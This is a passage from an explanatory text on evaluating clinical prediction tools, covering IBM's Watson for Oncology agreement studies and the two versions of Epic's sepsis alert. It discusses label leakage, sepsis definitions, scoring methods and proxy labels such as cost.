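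Cost also affected how often doctors agreed with Watson. Watson recommended trastuzumab for breast cancers that respond to it, but many Chinese patients could not afford the drug and had chemotherapy first. In South Korea, researchers found that national insurance didn't cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Agreement also varied by disease within a single country. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* summarises a Thai review in which agreement ranged from 56% for cervical cancer to 94% for rectal cancer.

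These are unusual cases of deployment shift, because Watson could agree less often with local doctors even if their patients were identical to those in New York. Its labels recorded what New York doctors would do with the drugs and insurance available there. Adding local treatments raises the agreement rate but doesn't necessarily help anyone. Nan Chen, who ran the Watson programme at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand, said that his oncologists saw little point in teaching Watson their own treatments so that it could recommend them back.

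Other disagreements came from individual patients' conditions. Zhou and colleagues describe a patient with both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended standard chemotherapy and radiation, which could have let the infection spread and kill the patient. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first. In another case, Watson did not recommend a common drug combination for colon cancer because a single blood test suggested poor kidney function. The doctors suspected the problem was temporary, repeated the test a week later, and gave the combination once the result had improved.

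### Agreement and benefit

Even if the 93% agreement rate were accurate, it would not show that patients do better with Watson. Suppose Watson agrees with a hospital's doctors on 930 of 1,000 patients. Those patients would have had the same treatment anyway, so Watson can help or harm only the other 70. If the doctors always switch to Watson's choice, it might be better for 50 patients and worse for 20, in which case the hospital should keep Watson, or the reverse, in which case the hospital should stop using it. The agreement rate is 93% either way. The rate also counts all disagreements equally, so recommending bevacizumab for a bleeding patient counts the same as choosing a different but equally good drug.

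Doctors who already know what they would prescribe may not want a tool that agrees with them. Vincent The of MRDM, a Dutch company helping IBM introduce Watson in the Netherlands, told STAT that he wanted to know whether it would "challenge us in our thinking". *As IBM Moves Forward, Study Finds Promise in Watson Health Decision-Making* (Spike, 2019) reports some evidence that it could. In an IBM study, doctors changed 13.6% of their treatment decisions after seeing Watson's information. This is a more useful measure than agreement because it counts the patients whom Watson could affect, but it doesn't show whether the new decisions were better.

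Tian and colleagues came closest to answering this question. Among their 235 stomach cancer patients, those whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived for 30.0 months on average, against 16.4 months for the others. After adjustment for cancer stage and two other features of the tumour, the risk of death at any given time was still about 63% lower in the matching group. This association does not by itself prove that following Watson saves lives.

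But nobody in the study followed Watson's advice, because the researchers entered the patients' details only after the doctors had chosen the treatments. The groups also differed from the start. Among patients whose treatment did not match Watson's advice, 52% had the most extensive spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 38% of the others. Doctors may depart from standard treatment because a patient is too frail or too ill for it. And 55 of the 107 patients in the group that did not match had received SOX, which the researchers regard as about as effective as the alternatives. If they are right, inferior drugs probably don't explain so large a gap, and differences between the patients are a better explanation.

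The argument for using Watson was strongest in hospitals with no cancer specialists. S.P. Somashekhar, who led the Manipal study, said that for every case his tumour board discussed, there were five it had no time for. At a hospital in Mongolia's capital that employed no oncologists, general doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to Scientific American. MSK's preferences may well be better than a generalist's guess, even if they are imperfect. But a hospital without oncologists would struggle to notice a dangerous recommendation. The agreement studies compared Watson with specialists, whereas a useful trial would have compared patients of general doctors who had Watson with patients of those who didn't.

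IBM had run no clinical trial of Watson when STAT investigated in 2017. Norden defended this by asking whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison doesn't hold, because almost everyone who falls from a plane without a parachute dies, whereas cancer patients without Watson still get treatment, often from a specialist. Norden gave his colleagues a different reason that June, warning in his slides that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best" and might do serious harm to the business.

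### The separate project at MD Anderson

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a different product from Watson for Oncology, and abandoned it. Critics often cite this failure as further evidence against Watson for Oncology. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reports that University of Texas auditors found $62.1 million of spending and breaches of the university system's procurement rules. The auditors did not examine whether the product's advice was medically sound.

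Louisa Roberts of IBM Watson Health made the same point in the company's defence, telling BioWorld that the audit "was not an assessment of the technology". IBM put the system's accuracy at almost 90% but had not yet published the results behind that number, so the project provides little evidence about whether the system was accurate. It does show how hard the product was to build. The team switched from leukaemia to lung cancer partway through, and planned pilots at two other hospitals never took place, according to a Forbes report that Best Practice AI quotes. Lynda Chin, who led the project, said that teaching a machine to read medical records, with their abbreviations and errors, was much harder than anyone had expected.

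### What happened to patients

IBM has since withdrawn Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 it agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Newer cancer advice tools use language models instead.

In 2018 IBM told Fortune that its oncology and genomics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. Morris wrote that no patients were harmed, but STAT had reported only that the slides did not mention any harm. If bad advice had harmed one patient in 1,000, or about 84 people, the agreement studies would have missed it because they compared prescriptions, not patient outcomes. If Watson had helped patients live longer in hospitals without an oncologist, the studies would have missed that too.

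## Why did the first Epic sepsis alert perform worse in hospitals than its maker reported?

Watson's advice was hard to verify because each patient receives only one course of treatment, but a hospital could check the Epic sepsis alert's predictions against its own records within days.

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's reaction to an infection. Patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics and fluids early, but doctors find sepsis hard to recognise because no single test confirms it and its first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in milder illnesses.

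Hundreds of American hospitals used the sepsis warning system that came with Epic's medical records software. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital used the system, measured 0.63.

### How Epic built version 1

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a penalised logistic regression. It works like the kidney model but gives a score from 0 to 100. "Penalised" means that the training loss includes a term that grows with the size of the weights, which makes the model less likely to fit patterns found only in its training cases. Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation.

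Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that Epic tried hundreds of variables and kept 50 as inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs, past hospital visits and medication orders. At Michigan, the software updated each patient's score every 20 minutes. Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6.

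Epic labelled its training data by using billing codes to decide which past patients had had sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the University of Michigan researchers, criticised both choices in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He said that departments and hospitals bill differently, so the codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis. He also said that Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, and "we know that clinicians miss sepsis".

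Suppose a patient becomes septic at midnight and nobody notices until ten in the morning. Epic's label puts the onset at ten, so the night counts as time before sepsis in the training data, even though a warning would have been most useful then. If nobody ever notices, the patient may have no billing code for sepsis and is then labeled as not having had it.

The model's inputs made this worse. An antibiotic order could mark the onset of sepsis in the label, and antibiotic orders were also among the inputs. The training algorithm worked correctly. It raises the weight of any input that helps match the label, so a model built this way will tend to treat a doctor's response to sepsis as a sign that sepsis is coming.

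### The Michigan count

Singh and his colleagues' test, published in 2021, covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. They identified sepsis by clinical criteria based on those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), rather than by billing codes. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), which supported the research, gives the main counts in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, although it sent alerts for 18% of all patients. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

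| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | about 6,080 | about 6,920 |
| No alert | 1,709 | about 29,820 | about 31,530 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was therefore 33%. PPV was 12%, or roughly eight alerts for each case caught. Choosing patients at random would have found one case in every 15, so the alert was only slightly better than random selection. It did worse as a warning of imminent sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reports that clinicians who reassessed patients every time the score passed the threshold would have needed 109 reassessments to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

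Tech Brew (2021) reported that the model was "only correct 63% of the time", which is a common misreading of AUROC. The model's AUROC of 0.63 means that when a patient with sepsis was paired with one without, the patient with sepsis had the higher score 63% of the time. The model was correct for about 80% of hospital stays, and a program that never sent an alert would have been correct for 93%.

Patients whose treatment would otherwise be late have the most to gain from an alert. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics before the onset of sepsis or within three hours of it, and 183 did not. Of the 1,709 it missed, 60% also received timely antibiotics, leaving about 680 with neither an alert nor prompt treatment. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the patients who did not get timely antibiotics, and it sent nearly 38 alerts across all patients for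 each one of these it flagged.

### How a late alert passes a test

An alert can come before the official onset of sepsis and still give the doctor no new information. Doctors order a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, when they suspect a serious infection. Here are two invented patients at a hospital with an alert threshold of 6.

| Time | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Score is 3 | Score is 3 |
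| 11:00 | Doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics | Doctor notices nothing unusual |
| 12:00 | Score rises to 9 because of the antibiotic order | Score rises to 7 because of a fast pulse and falling blood pressure |
| 14:00 | Patient meets the criteria for sepsis | Patient meets the criteria for sepsis |
| 15:00 | Treatment continues | Doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics |

A test that counts every score before 14:00 records a success for both patients, each with two hours' warning. This is fair for patient B, because a doctor who saw the alert could have started treatment three hours sooner. But patient A's doctor had already acted an hour before the alert. If the test counts only scores from before the doctor's first order, patient B is still a success, but patient A is a missed case with a highest score of 3.

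Patient A's alert is an example of label leakage. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* describes a cruder kind, in which models predict what will happen during a hospital stay from diagnosis codes that staff finalise only after the patient has left. Such a model might "predict" a death from a code for brain death. A hospital that tried to run it live would soon discover the problem, because the codes would not be available yet.

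Leaks can also come from how developers divide the records. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of training data that follow septic patients only until sepsis begins and everyone else until discharge. A model can then learn that anyone coming off a ventilator is safe, because patients usually come off ventilators near the end of a stay.

Antibiotic orders are harder to catch than either of these. They are in the live record, so the score rises on the ward just as it did in testing. The model can therefore reproduce its test result in daily use, even though the score rises after the doctor already knows about the sepsis.

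### Scores from before treatment

Singh and other Michigan researchers later measured how much the model depended on such cases. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) covered 77,582 hospital stays between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The researchers treated four kinds of order as signs that staff suspected sepsis: blood cultures, antibiotics, intravenous fluids and tests for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

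They then scored the model three times on the same hospital's patients, changing only which predictions counted.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.62 is close to the 2021 result, which also excluded predictions made after onset. The 0.47 is no better than guessing. The PPV was also about what guessing would give, since 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients. At that stage, an alert gave doctors no reason to think a flagged patient was in more danger than any other.

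Blood cultures made the most difference of the four signs. AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the culture order, and 0.61 when they counted only those made before the order for fluids. This fits the explanation that the model was picking up doctors' suspicion, because doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, and fewer than a third of the septic patients had an order for fluids. In a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said the team suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" of sepsis.

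A more innocent explanation is that any model does worse early in a stay because it has less data. The median septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the criteria were met. In one of two checks, Kamran and colleagues sorted the septic patients into five groups by the number of orders available when treatment began. In all five groups, the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met. The difference shrank as the number of orders grew, so scarce data accounted for part of the fall.

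For the second check, they built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits. It used no orders, so it couldn't learn from what doctors had decided to do. Moving to the earlier cut-off lowered its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.51 and that of Epic's model from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model shows roughly how much an earlier cut-off lowers any model's AUROC, then about 0.09 of Epic's fall of 0.15 came from the harder task and the other 0.06 from reliance on clinicians' orders. The split is rough because the same lack of data can affect two models differently.

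This comparison also counts slightly in Epic's favour, because a model with no access to orders was still almost useless before doctors had acted. Removing the leak would not by itself have produced a good early warning. However, the researchers built that model as a benchmark and were not trying to make the best one they could. Epic's later version 2 did much better on the same kind of test.

The scoring method may also have shifted the figures. Kamran and colleagues represented each stay by its highest score in the period counted, and a longer period gives more chances of a high score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, warn that this makes a model look better than it is when patients without sepsis go home sooner. At Michigan, septic patients stayed for a median of 268 hours and the others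 for 86, which probably raised the 0.87. When only scores before the onset of sepsis counted, the method may have lowered the figure instead, because half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours, while patients without sepsis could reach a high score at any time in their stay. The method therefore probably explains some of the drop from 0.87 to 0.62.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study, saying its set-up was hypothetical. As Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms.

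This is true of the alert count, but it can't explain the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range, and raising it would have reduced sensitivity to below 33%. TechTarget describes a study of five other hospitals that tried thresholds of 8 to 10. At those thresholds, the model missed a larger share of true cases than older scoring rules did, and staff had typically acted one to two and a half hours before the score reached the threshold.

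Epic also said that the model is meant to find patients who are hard to recognise, and that it would probably have identified 183 who might otherwise have been missed. These are the flagged patients whose antibiotics were late. Counting them is a reasonable way to measure the benefit, and a hospital might accept 38 alerts for each such patient if every alert took a nurse one minute. But if the model is meant to find patients whom doctors have overlooked, it should be judged on the predictions it makes before doctors act, and on those it scored 0.47.

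A better defence is that hospitals would otherwise use something worse. Barey told Siwicki that in Epic's own analysis the model found about 10% more septic patients than SIRS, a common checklist based on signs of inflammation, and sent alerts for 27% fewer patients. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) compared the model with the early warning score that five Colorado hospitals already used. Epic's model also did better there, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.62 for the older score. One of the researchers worked for Epic, but the paper also reports a weakness in timing, as the model reached its threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test. The model didn't run in those hospitals' emergency departments, which may explain part of the delay.

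Some hospitals reported that patients did better with the alert. The strongest evidence is a 2019 randomised trial of nearly 600 emergency patients at MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland. The alert stayed hidden for about half of the patients and went to doctors and pharmacists for the rest. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) reports that septic patients in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours in the other group. They also spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5. Hospital Healthcare adds that neither hospital deaths nor length of stay differed significantly.

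MetroHealth's result is compatible with Michigan's. A doctor who already suspects sepsis may still take an hour to order the drug, and an alert that also reaches a pharmacist can shorten the wait even if it identifies no case that doctors had missed. The trial tested the alert together with the staff's response to it, so another hospital might not get the same benefit from the same software. Kamran and colleagues cite one study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

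In 2024 Epic responded to the second Michigan study by telling Becker's Hospital Review that its model had cut the odds of death from sepsis by 44%. That figure matches the result of *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023), which compared deaths at one centre before and after it began using the score. Other changes between the two periods, including other efforts to improve sepsis care, could have contributed to the result. The researchers described their study as "hypothesis generating" and called for a more rigorous design.

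### Definition or model?

Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. The Colorado study helps test this because it kept billing codes as the label but used hospitals outside Michigan. Its AUROC of 0.73 is only slightly below the bottom of Epic's range. Michigan's AUROC, measured with clinical criteria and a cut-off at onset, is 0.63, a further 0.10 lower. On this comparison, at least half of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from the change in definition. The comparison is imperfect because the patients also differed and the model's performance varies between hospitals, as Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* explains.

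PPV, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, differs even more, at 44% in Colorado and 12% at Michigan. Much of the gap arises because 18% of the Colorado stays counted as sepsis, by billing codes, against 7% at Michigan, by clinical criteria. If a hospital with Michigan's sepsis rate had Colorado's sensitivity (66%) and its rate of false alarms among patients without sepsis (about 19%), PPV would be about 20%. The remaining drop, from 20% to 12%, arises because the model caught half as large a share of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

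The timing of predictions seems to matter more than which patients count as septic. At the same hospital and with the same sepsis criteria, the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.87 when Kamran and colleagues included later predictions. Even if a good part of that increase is due to the scoring method, the increase is larger than the whole gap between Epic's figures and the 2021 result. Epic could have reported its own test accurately and still given hospitals a false idea of how much warning they would get.

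So the definition of sepsis probably explains most of the 2021 gap. But that doesn't excuse the model's performance, because Epic also used this definition to train it. A hospital can test the model against better criteria, but this doesn't change the weights, which were fitted to billing codes and the time when clinicians intervened. The fall to 0.47 is due partly to those weights and partly to the difficulty of spotting sepsis before a doctor does.

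Clinical criteria can also miss cases. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the Sepsis-3 definition that requires both a culture and antibiotics as evidence of a suspected infection. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated therefore doesn't count as a case, like the patients in the kidney example whose injuries nobody measured. By this definition, the first Epic model had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 at four health systems, but its performance fell when the researchers moved the cut-off to the first sign of clinician recognition. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the model in August 2025.

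## Did better labels and local training repair the sepsis alert?

Epic began work on a second version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study criticised the first, and released it in 2022. Epic changed the label, the type of model and the source of the training records. Researchers, including some of the first version's critics, then ran both versions on the same patients. Their results are a good test of how far better supervision can improve a clinical tool.

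### What Epic changed

Version 1 learned from billing codes, while version 2 learns from Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition published in 2016. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function close together in time. Researchers infer that staff suspected an infection when someone orders a culture of blood or another body fluid and the patient gets antibiotics. Organ function counts as worse when the patient's SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score, which measures how well organs such as the lungs and kidneys are working, rises by at least two points. An Epic spokesperson said in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) that Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed its first model.

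Version 2 also replaces version 1's weighted sum of inputs with gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pulse is above 110. The training algorithm builds many small trees in sequence, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones, and the final score combines them all. In such a model, a fast pulse can raise the score more when blood pressure is low, whereas a simple weighted sum adds the same amount for a fast pulse in every patient.

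Hospitals can also train version 2 on their own records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system with nine hospitals, did this. Epic supplied the design and the list of inputs, and the health system trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits) from early 2023. The inputs still include medicines patients have received, so the model could still pick up doctors' suspicions, as version 1 had.

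### Results at four health systems

Wong and colleagues collected live scores from 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Each system had trained version 2 on its own past patients. Version 2 sent the alerts while version 1 ran in the background. The researchers counted only scores from before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. At each site, they set the threshold so that version 2 caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

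| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | PPV | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity was only 7% to 14%. *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported Epic's claim that early users were seeing fewer false positives, and these figures support it. Epic's own test results also held up this time. It had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and only Michigan was below that range, by 0.01.

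Epic made all its changes at once, so it is hard to say which helped most. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 without local training at three hospitals in the Boston area. With a similar scoring method, they got an AUROC of 0.86, well within the range for the locally trained models. The patients were different, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that hospitals can get much of the improvement without local training.

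The last column of the table changes what 60% sensitivity means. Version 2's scores are unreliable in the first hour without the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, and Epic recommends ignoring them until then. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff didn't need an alert, but a hospital planning to rely on version 2 in its emergency department should count them.

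The thresholds also varied widely. Epic recommended a starting threshold of 25, according to Tuttle and colleagues. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases counted at Michigan but more than 60% at the other three sites. Each hospital therefore has to choose a threshold using its own patients, even after training the model on its own records.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Judging both versions by Sepsis-3 favours version 2, because only version 2 learned from that definition. To check whether its performance depended on the definition, Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. They then compared the scores with Sepsis-3 and two other definitions, SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge the quality of hospital care, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC uses to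 track how common sepsis is.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The PPVs and warning times are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms. Version 2 ranked patients well under all three definitions, so its good results don't depend on testing it against its own label. But the choice of definition can still make it look better or worse. SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC, 0.94, but its PPV was only 5.9%, well below that of Sepsis-3, because fewer patients met the definition.

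The mix of patients matters even more. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and most of these people were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The patient mix may also help explain why, of Wong and colleagues' four sites, the AUROC was highest at Emory and MetroHealth, where half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less. Wong and colleagues add that sepsis that begins in hospital is more complex and harder to predict than sepsis present on arrival.

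### Scores from before staff acted

The best evidence that Epic fixed most of the label leakage comes from tests that counted only scores from before staff acted. When Kamran and colleagues did this for version 1, its AUROC dropped by 0.15, to 0.47. Wong and colleagues did a similar test on version 2, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 and was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases that version 2 caught, its median warning time before the first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four sites.

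Dutta and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The same cut-off lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.02 at Wong and colleagues' four sites. But Dutta and colleagues found no fall when they used the first order for cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off instead, and they concluded that version 2 did not perform significantly worse when measured before clinicians recognised sepsis.

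That conclusion is too favorable for Sepsis-3, because the study defined onset as the time of the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first. Moving the cut-off to those orders therefore removed few scores and could hardly have revealed a leak, so only the lactate order could properly test for one.

However, the fall to 0.75 probably exaggerates the leak. The AUROC fell, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. If a model gets worse at ranking patients, its PPV should also drop, unless sepsis is more common in the group. The most likely explanation is that this analysis mostly kept patients who had a lactate test at some point. Doctors order the test for people who look seriously ill, and septic patients are harder to pick out in such a group. Some of the fall in AUROC would then come from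 a harder comparison, as with the patients admitted from the emergency department.

### How one model can score both 0.86 and 0.62

Tuttle and colleagues calculated both AUROCs from the same model and the same 31,951 hospitalisations. For the 0.86, they used one score per patient, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. For the 0.62, they took the highest score from the past two hours for every patient still in hospital at each hour of the stay, checked who developed sepsis in the next eight hours, and averaged the hourly results.

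An invented example shows how the two methods can give different results. A patient has a score of 25 on the second day, shortly before developing sepsis. Ten other patients had scores below 5 and went home within four hours. Another ten are seriously ill but never develop sepsis, and five of them score above 25 throughout their stay while the other five score below it. With one score per patient, the septic patient ranks above 15 of the other 20, for an AUROC of 0.75. On the second day, only the ten seriously ill patients are still there, and the septic patient ranks above five of them, for an AUROC of 0.5. A nurse who gets an alert that day has to tell the septic patient apart from those ten, so the 0.5 is more relevant.

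The same thing happened on a larger scale in Tuttle and colleagues' hospitals, where the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it. But using one score per patient can also make a model look worse. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) tested a different sepsis model on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin for *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*. Patients without sepsis often had longer records than septic patients had before onset, so they had more chances of a high score by luck. When the researchers evened out the length of the records, the AUROC based on each patient's highest score rose by 0.08.

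Other researchers who scored individual predictions reported AUROCs above 0.62. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Both groups used locally trained models, which may explain some of the gap, but how they combined the predictions may explain more. In Tuttle and colleagues' hospitals, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and scores were also highest soon after arrival. Pooling predictions from all hours, as the other two groups seem to have done, therefore raises the AUROC because scores are high when sepsis most often begins. Comparing patients at the same hour removes this effect.

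I would use one score per patient to judge a tool that puts people on a watch list once during their stay. The hourly comparison is closer to what nurses experience when a tool keeps interrupting them.

### How many alerts staff would get

At a threshold of 9, version 2 would have caught 82% of the Sepsis-3 cases at Mass General Brigham, but it would have flagged 21% of all encounters. That is about 42,000 encounters in five and a half months, about 4,800 of which involved sepsis. Across the nine hospitals, it is about 250 newly flagged patients a day, about 29 of them with sepsis. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but no threshold gave a PPV above 50%.

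These figures count each patient once, although version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues calculated how many high scores staff would have to check to find one that came within four hours of sepsis. The number ranged from 24 at Emory to 69 at Michigan. For sepsis at any point later in the stay, it was between four and eight. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted predictions.

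Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for the same patient to spare their staff. In the Berlin data, a threshold that caught 80% of upcoming sepsis produced 0.55 alarms an hour for each patient without sepsis, or 11 an hour in a unit with 20 such patients. Muting each patient's alarms for four hours after the first one cut the unit's total to about three an hour.

But muting can hide useful warnings. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, and the mute then blocks the alert that would have come just before onset.

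### What the Sepsis-3 label misses

Sepsis-3 is a better label than a billing code, but it requires cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treats is labeled as not having it. If version 2 flags such a patient in a test, the alert counts as a false alarm. The reported PPVs may therefore be somewhat too low.

The label can also count patients as septic when they have no infection. For example, a patient's kidneys may be failing because of heart disease, and a cautious doctor may order cultures and give antibiotics until the results come back. That patient can meet the Sepsis-3 criteria. Dutta and colleagues note that Sepsis-3's test for infection catches more true infections than the CDC's but more often misclassifies patients who have none. According to *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance*, the difficulty of deciding afterwards who had sepsis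 complicates both training and testing.

Version 2 has in effect learned to predict which patients staff will soon treat for sepsis. This is more useful than version 1, which tended to alert after doctors had acted, because a few hours' warning could speed up treatment. But version 2's training data includes no confirmed examples of the patients who most need an alert, those whose sepsis everyone missed.

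Live alerts can also inflate their own measured accuracy. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient with failing organs, those orders may cause the patient to be counted as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis was no more common after the hospitals introduced version 2 than before. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from doctors, and their AUROC of 0.89 suggests that this effect was not the main reason for the good results elsewhere.

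The timing of the label is another problem. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). An alert 3.4 hours before onset, the median at Mass General Brigham, would therefore come more than three hours after the average time these clinicians chose.

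This comparison is rough because it is based on eight cases, and sepsis is probably easier to spot in a written description than on a busy ward. But more training on the same label would not remove the delay, because a model that flagged every patient exactly at Sepsis-3 onset would match the label perfectly and still be seven hours late by these clinicians' judgement.

### Hospitals still using version 1

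Most of the published research is still on version 1. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and that researchers had since validated the current sepsis model at four health systems. This is a fair defence of version 2, but it doesn't apply to hospitals that never switched.

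According to Epic, 125 healthcare organisations were using version 1 in May 2025 and 78 were using version 2. By August, about three years after Epic released version 2, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had it, but version 1 still had more users.

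## What goes wrong when the label is a poor stand-in for the patient's need?

Epic's original label, billing codes, and the Sepsis-3 criteria that replaced it were both attempts to record sepsis. Some tools learn from a label that records something other than the illness. The best-known example is a risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra nursing care. The score predicted each patient's medical costs.

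Cost is a proxy target. An insurer can record it accurately, but it is the wrong quantity because the hospital wants to know how ill the patient is. With label bias, the label is the right quantity, but people record it less accurately for some groups than for others. If doctors miss heart failure more often in women than in men, the label "heart failure diagnosed" is wrong more often for women. Researchers often call both problems label bias, but the remedies differ. A developer can fix a proxy target by predicting a different quantity, whereas fixing label bias means correcting the records.

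### Why more data doesn't help

With the usual loss functions, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the average label of patients who share the same inputs. That average has two parts:

best prediction = average need + average of (label − need)

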